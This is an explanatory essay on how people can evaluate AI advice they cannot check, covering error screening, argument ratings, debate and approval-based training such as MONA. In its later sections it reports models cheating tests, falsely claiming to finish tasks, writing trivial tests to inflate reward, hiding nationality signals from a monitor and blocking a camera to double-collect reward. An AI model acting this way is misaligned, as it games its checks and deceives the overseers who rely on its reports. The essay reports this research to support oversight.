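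When nobody can test a whole recommendation, some of its parts may still have clear answers. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

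Suppose an AI system advises a city to buy an empty hotel for homeless people, and the city's housing panel thinks this is a mistake. The advice may depend on four claims. The first is that the building needs few repairs, which a surveyor can settle in a week. The second is that the law allows the purchase, which a lawyer can settle. The third is that most residents will stay at least a year. Records from similar hotels can help with this, although those hotels may have housed different people. The fourth is that permanent rooms matter more than a larger number of temporary beds, which is a question of values that the city has to answer for itself.

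Checking the claims in this way can reveal that the panel rejected the advice because it made a simple factual mistake, such as relying on an outdated belief about the building. But it can't verify a whole plan the way a proof checker verifies a proof, since a plan with four sound claims can still fail because of a fifth that nobody thought to examine. The claims that matter most are also often the last to be settled.

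### Recognising advice one could not have produced

People can often recognise good advice that they could not have produced. If this is usually true of policy advice, better advice will rarely keep looking wrong to raters, and the argument loses most of its force.

The history of the number 9/4 supports this objection, because specialists could understand within weeks a method that they had not found in half a century. Before proving that no method could do better, OpenAI announced at the start of October 2026 that 9/4 was achievable, a large improvement on the 2.371 that people had reached after more than fifty years of work. Maier reports that Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof and that other mathematicians extended the result. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had explained it for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit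 algorithm)*.

They recognised an argument, however, rather than a bare answer. If someone had just written "9/4" on a blackboard in 2021, other mathematicians would have had no reason to believe it. Good advice is much easier to recognise than to produce when it comes with its own evidence, as a proof does. A housing plan comes with reasons, but the evidence that residents will stay can only come later. The researchers who compared untested ideas in AI had the same difficulty.

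Readers can also accept an argument and miss its most valuable part. OpenAI's November paper contains a result about how large a circuit must be to detect repeated items in a list. According to Go Check Yourself, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that this result overcomes a long-standing barrier in the theory of circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, also claims that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. That may be an exaggeration, since the paper explains the connection to ordinary circuits. But it took two outside specialists to draw attention to the result, and a panel without such specialists could have rated the paper highly and still underrated it.

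A related objection is that an adviser can explain its advice. A good explanation may correct a mistaken belief that raters share, so the adviser would be penalised less often for contradicting it. In the earlier example, with b at 20% and p at 80%, explanations would have to remove almost half of the shared errors before a perfect adviser scored as well as a second expert. Explanations can do this only if raters hear them before giving their verdicts. TASTE and similar benchmarks fix the labels beforehand, so no explanation can change the score.

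Explanations of bad advice can be persuasive too. Suppose an adviser persuades raters in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. If it is right in half of all disagreements, 60% of the raters' changes of mind are improvements. If it is right in only a fifth, just 27% are improvements, and its explanations do more harm than good. The raters see only that they have been persuaded, which happens in 50% of disagreements in the first case and 44% in the second.

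Whether explanation helps therefore depends on how much more persuasive the truth is than a well-argued mistake. Debate between AI models is meant to widen that difference. The earlier experiments with small language models suggest that training on approval may narrow it.

### Errors that survive review

Raters who judge advice by whether it looks right will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the errors raters accept will become a serious problem as AI systems take over AI safety research, even if none of the systems tries to deceive anyone. They are concerned with the final product of that research, an estimate of how likely a new AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers would use this estimate to decide whether to release the system.

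Human research contains errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers will find those of AI systems harder to catch:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly of the kinds they miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** AI systems make errors that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
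- **Correlated research.** Copies of one model share their training and their blind spots. Ten papers that all point to the same conclusion may depend on one mistaken assumption.
- **Volume.** AI systems can produce far more research than people can, and connections between errors are harder to spot in a larger body of work.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** The safety of a very advanced system may depend on ideas that no human reviewer understands.

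To illustrate optimisation pressure, suppose a body of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18, half of which are subtle. If training on approval then reduces the obvious errors from 90 to 10 and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, reviewers find 10 errors and miss 10. Nine of the missed errors are subtle.

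The research in this example has improved, since reviewers now miss 10 errors instead of 18. But they used to catch 82% of errors and now catch only half. Reviewers who found 10 errors and still assumed they catch 82% would expect about two more, when there are really 10 more. Optimisation pressure can therefore make people overconfident without making the research worse. To conclude that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research, one also has to believe that training adds subtle errors or that some of the other four reasons are important.

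Some of those reasons have better support than others. The evidence for correlated errors is strong, since the three leading model judges described earlier provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Human researchers share assumptions too, as believers in the aether did, so it matters which group shares more. Alien mistakes may escape a reviewer who is looking for familiar ones, or they may stand out because they are strange. The matrix proof shows that people can safely rely on an argument they don't yet understand if a computer can check it, but no program can check a judgment about how a safety test relates to real use.

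Bowkis and colleagues also point to errors in current models, though these are mostly easy to catch. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce work that looks better than it is, but they can't show how many subtler errors reviewers have missed.

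The best reply is that fields recover from bad judgment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that physics progressed despite belief in the aether, because later experiments exposed the mistake, but they say such correction works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think AI safety is in an even worse position, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that it was wrongly assessed as safe.

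A government that runs job centres on a mistaken theory can compare results, change the programme and try again next year. But if its advisers and their reviewers all misjudge how a rival will respond to an ultimatum, it may discover the mistake only after a war has started.

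## What ratings can be used for

A government deciding how much to rely on advice about an ultimatum can't find out in time whether the advice is right. Ratings can help with that decision if experts are asked to judge something easier than which plan will work best. For example, an expert who can't tell which of two housing plans will house more people may still notice that one counts the same building twice.

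### Screening out errors that experts notice

Evaluators can measure how well raters catch errors by planting errors in the work they review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Combining reviews also accumulates their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

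Human experts miss many planted errors too. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, planted errors in some of the ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors and a similar share of omissions.

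Suppose a council receives 100 plans, 30 of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers do as well as the *EduPanel* experts. They will reject about 13 flawed plans and 7 sound ones. About two-thirds of the rejected plans are flawed, so a rejection is informative. But 17 of the 80 plans that pass (21%) are also flawed, compared with 30% before the review. If the reviewers caught 90% of the flawed plans and still rejected 7 sound ones, only 3 of the 66 plans that passed would be flawed. Screening therefore works well for errors that reviewers nearly always catch, and an evaluator has to find out which kinds of error those are.

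AI models can already do some of this screening. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment plans from published AI papers and made a second version of each with one added flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the sound plan both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. This probably understates its ability to catch ordinary flaws, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. They also estimate that about 14% of the pairs were invalid, for example because the change was not really a flaw.

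The models' mistakes often came from preferring a flawed plan because it looked more specific or followed common practice. One model identified an information leak in a plan's experiment but did not count it against the plan because the plan disclosed it. If used to screen plans, such a model would be worst at catching errors that look conventional, which human reviewers may also miss.

An evaluation of a screen should count the good advice it rejects as well as the bad advice it stops. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tests a system for AI-assisted social science in which a human researcher can refuse to approve a flawed study. It counts that refusal as a success because the unreliable result goes no further. That is reasonable, but a researcher could stop every flawed study by refusing all studies, including the sound ones.

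### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Raters who disagree about a policy may still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to questions with no known answer and no accepted method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet people on both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

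Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities:

- **Centrality** is how much of the original position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength** is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness** is the proportion of the critique that is true.
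- **Clarity** is how precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means.

Raters also recorded how much of the critique was irrelevant and whether it kept to a single issue, then gave an overall score. The first two scores combine into a measure of damage:

share of the position refuted = centrality × strength

Cooper and colleagues multiply the importance of the claim a critique attacks by how much the critique weakens it, because raters often disagreed about how to divide a critique's merits between the two. A critique that completely refutes a minor claim might score 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as one that slightly weakens the main claim (1 × 0.2).

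One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to Critique A, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to Critique B, the second premise does, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to.

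| Score | Critique A, rated by Cooper | Critique A, rated by Claude Opus 4 | Critique B, rated by Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Critique A fails because the first premise only reports what someone believes, and a person can report a moral belief without endorsing it. The two other people who rated it gave it 0.00 and 0.05 overall. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, was misled by the word "ought". Readers can see the mistake whether or not they think facts can ever imply moral duties.

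Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater scored 211, so a model that matches the dataset's ratings mostly matches one person's. To see whether others would agree, four to six people rated a random sample of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences in meetings. They were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument itself. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, including one about a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected.

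Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed theirs at birth, and claimed the two are equally unfree. Its overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling each rater found the comparison. More often, raters disagreed about what a text meant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments makes judgments less subjective but not fully objective.

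They also warn that a model could score well by using writing style to recognise who wrote each critique. Most AI-written critiques in the dataset are weak, and nearly all the long ones by the researchers are strong.

Policy arguments raise a further difficulty because they depend on facts about the future. Suppose a critic of a plan to house people in a former hotel says that most residents will leave within a year. Raters can agree that this would ruin the plan, which gives the critique high centrality, but its strength depends on whether the residents do leave. Cooper and colleagues' instructions allow raters to use their own guess when a factual claim is hard to check. Ratings of arguments can therefore show a council which objections to a plan remain unanswered, but the council still has to find out whether those objections are true.

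### Testing raters on past decisions

An evaluator can test raters' guesses on past decisions whose results are known, ideally ones tested in randomised trials. The raters read the proposals as they stood at the time and say which would work better.

The evaluator can then give more weight to raters with better records. If raters make independent errors on two-option questions, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

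weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first rater outvotes the other two together. The weighted vote gives the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple majority. The weights exaggerate the evidence if the raters tend to make the same errors.

Short records can also mislead. A rater who is right 60% of the time in the long run has a 5% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 past cases right, an apparent accuracy of 80% or better. Among ten such raters, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. An evaluator who picks the rater with the best record out of many should therefore expect that rater to do worse on new cases.

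A more serious problem is leakage, where raters have already seen the result they are supposed to predict. Suppose a model has memorised the results of 40 out of 100 past policies and is right about 60% of the others. It will score 76%, but on new policies it will be right only 60% of the time. Removing names and dates may not help, since a model can recognise the American housing-voucher experiment from its design, and human experts may remember it too.

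In *Tampered ML*, one model justified choosing a flawed plan by claiming to recall what the original paper had done, but its recollection was wrong. If the recollection had been correct, the model would have received credit for judgment it had not used.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research completed after their training data ends. Older models have earlier cut-off dates, so they can be tested on more finished projects, though the findings may not apply to newer models. An evaluator could also seal the results of a trial until the raters have answered, which would prevent the results from leaking to people as well as to AI systems.

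Avoiding leakage makes the test cases less like the decisions that matter most. If both the decision and its result must be recent, the cases will mostly be policies that work or fail within months. An evaluator could instead use a 1996 housing plan whose 30-year results have just become available, but interest rates, building costs and the law have changed. Past cases also leave out options that nobody tried. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was a poor guide to whose long-term estimates to believe, and a record on recent policies may be an equally poor guide to advice on a 30-year plan.

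### Critics and debate

Raters may catch more errors in a piece of advice if a critic, which can be an AI model, points them out. Another approach is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either of them, decides which is right. Debate may help if false claims are harder to defend against an equally capable opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in short speeches, and participants chose between the claims before and after reading the speeches. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one claim, which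 was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The published percentages imply that the first group had only 92 people and the second only 80. The nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance, and part of the debate group's rise may have been a return to normal after an unusually low start. The results are stronger evidence that debate helps people than that it helps more than a single adviser.

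Combining several people's verdicts gave higher scores. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by each person's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other participants brought no further improvement.

AI judges improved less consistently. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges deliberate after a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. An organisation that wants AI judges to discuss advice should therefore use several models.

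Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model answered programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether the answers were right. In three of five pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

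Critics can also make training on approval safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on math problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic that earned rewards for persuading the judge that answers were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

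This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. People can be swayed in similar ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Techniques such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whichever suspect was guilty.

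Most of these experiments used questions with a definite answer, which a judge can often settle by checking one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues object that assessing whether a new AI system is safe will probably depend on many uncertain, related pieces of evidence. Debate and similar methods break a large question into smaller ones, but they have no good way to combine the answers when the same mistake could affect several of them.

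Policy advice can raise the same difficulty. Suppose a city thinks a housing plan is as likely to succeed as to fail, and then receives four favourable reports. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the plan will succeed as if it will fail. If the reports are independent, the odds of success become 81 to 1, or about 99%. If all four rely on the same survey of tenants, together they may provide no more evidence than one report, in which case the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. A judge who checked each report separately might find nothing wrong with any of them and still be far too confident that the plan will succeed.

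Debate may still help, because a good critic could point out the shared survey. But the judge would have to decide how much to discount the reports, and other connections may be harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases, some of whom propose mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another before combining them.

### Approval as permission

An organisation can use ratings of AI advice as permission to act, without treating them as estimates of how good the advice is. Similarly, a finance director who signs off a purchase confirms that she understands and accepts it, though she may think a better one exists.

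In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building AI systems around this kind of approval. An approval-directed agent predicts how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones. The overseer's understanding would limit its play, but it would have no reason to pursue a long plan that the overseer had not foreseen.

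Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected future rewards

The system can therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless and pays off later, even if the overseer would object to the whole plan. MONA replaces the second term:

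reward now + overseer's approval

Here approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. When trained with MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

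In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do it. In a third experiment, a simple simulation, a system under ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could collect the same reward twice, and MONA again prevented this.

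An overseer who wants to prevent hidden plans must give approval without using outcomes, although an evaluator needs outcomes to know whether advice is good. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the model started hiding nationality again because doing so improved those decisions.

MONA also doesn't stop a system from misbehaving in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer, and the system still has a reason to make its next step look better than it is. The overseer therefore has to be able to judge each step, which may mean keeping steps small. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

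The overseer also blocks superior plans that nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA would probably never play AlphaGo's move 37. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure could be. Suppose a plan that the overseer can't follow has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. It gains 7 points on average, so refusing it is a mistake. If a failure would lose 200 points instead, the plan loses 11 on average, and refusing it is right. A city choosing between job-training schemes can reasonably try some that its experts don't understand, but a government considering an ultimatum has a much stronger case for insisting on reasons it can follow.

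### What a rating study can claim

Suppose a study finds that housing officials prefer an AI system's plans to those written by city staff. A headline might report that AI gives better housing advice than officials do, which the study hasn't shown. An accurate statement would identify the raters, because other people might prefer different plans, and say how long they spent, because first impressions can change. It would give the exact question, since an official who finds a plan interesting may not expect it to work. It would also report how often the raters agreed and which results nobody has observed. For an imaginary study, it might read:

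Between March and May 2026, twelve housing officials from three cities compared 120 pairs of unsigned plans, with one plan in each pair written by an AI system and the other by city staff. Two officials judged each pair separately, spending about 30 minutes on it, and answered the question "Which plan would you recommend to your council?" They chose the AI system's plan in 60% of the 240 judgments (95% confidence interval 53% to 67% for similar pairs judged by the same officials). The two officials agreed on 64% of pairs, compared with 52% expected by chance. No city has carried out any of the plans, so we do not know whether the AI system's plans or the staff's would house more people.
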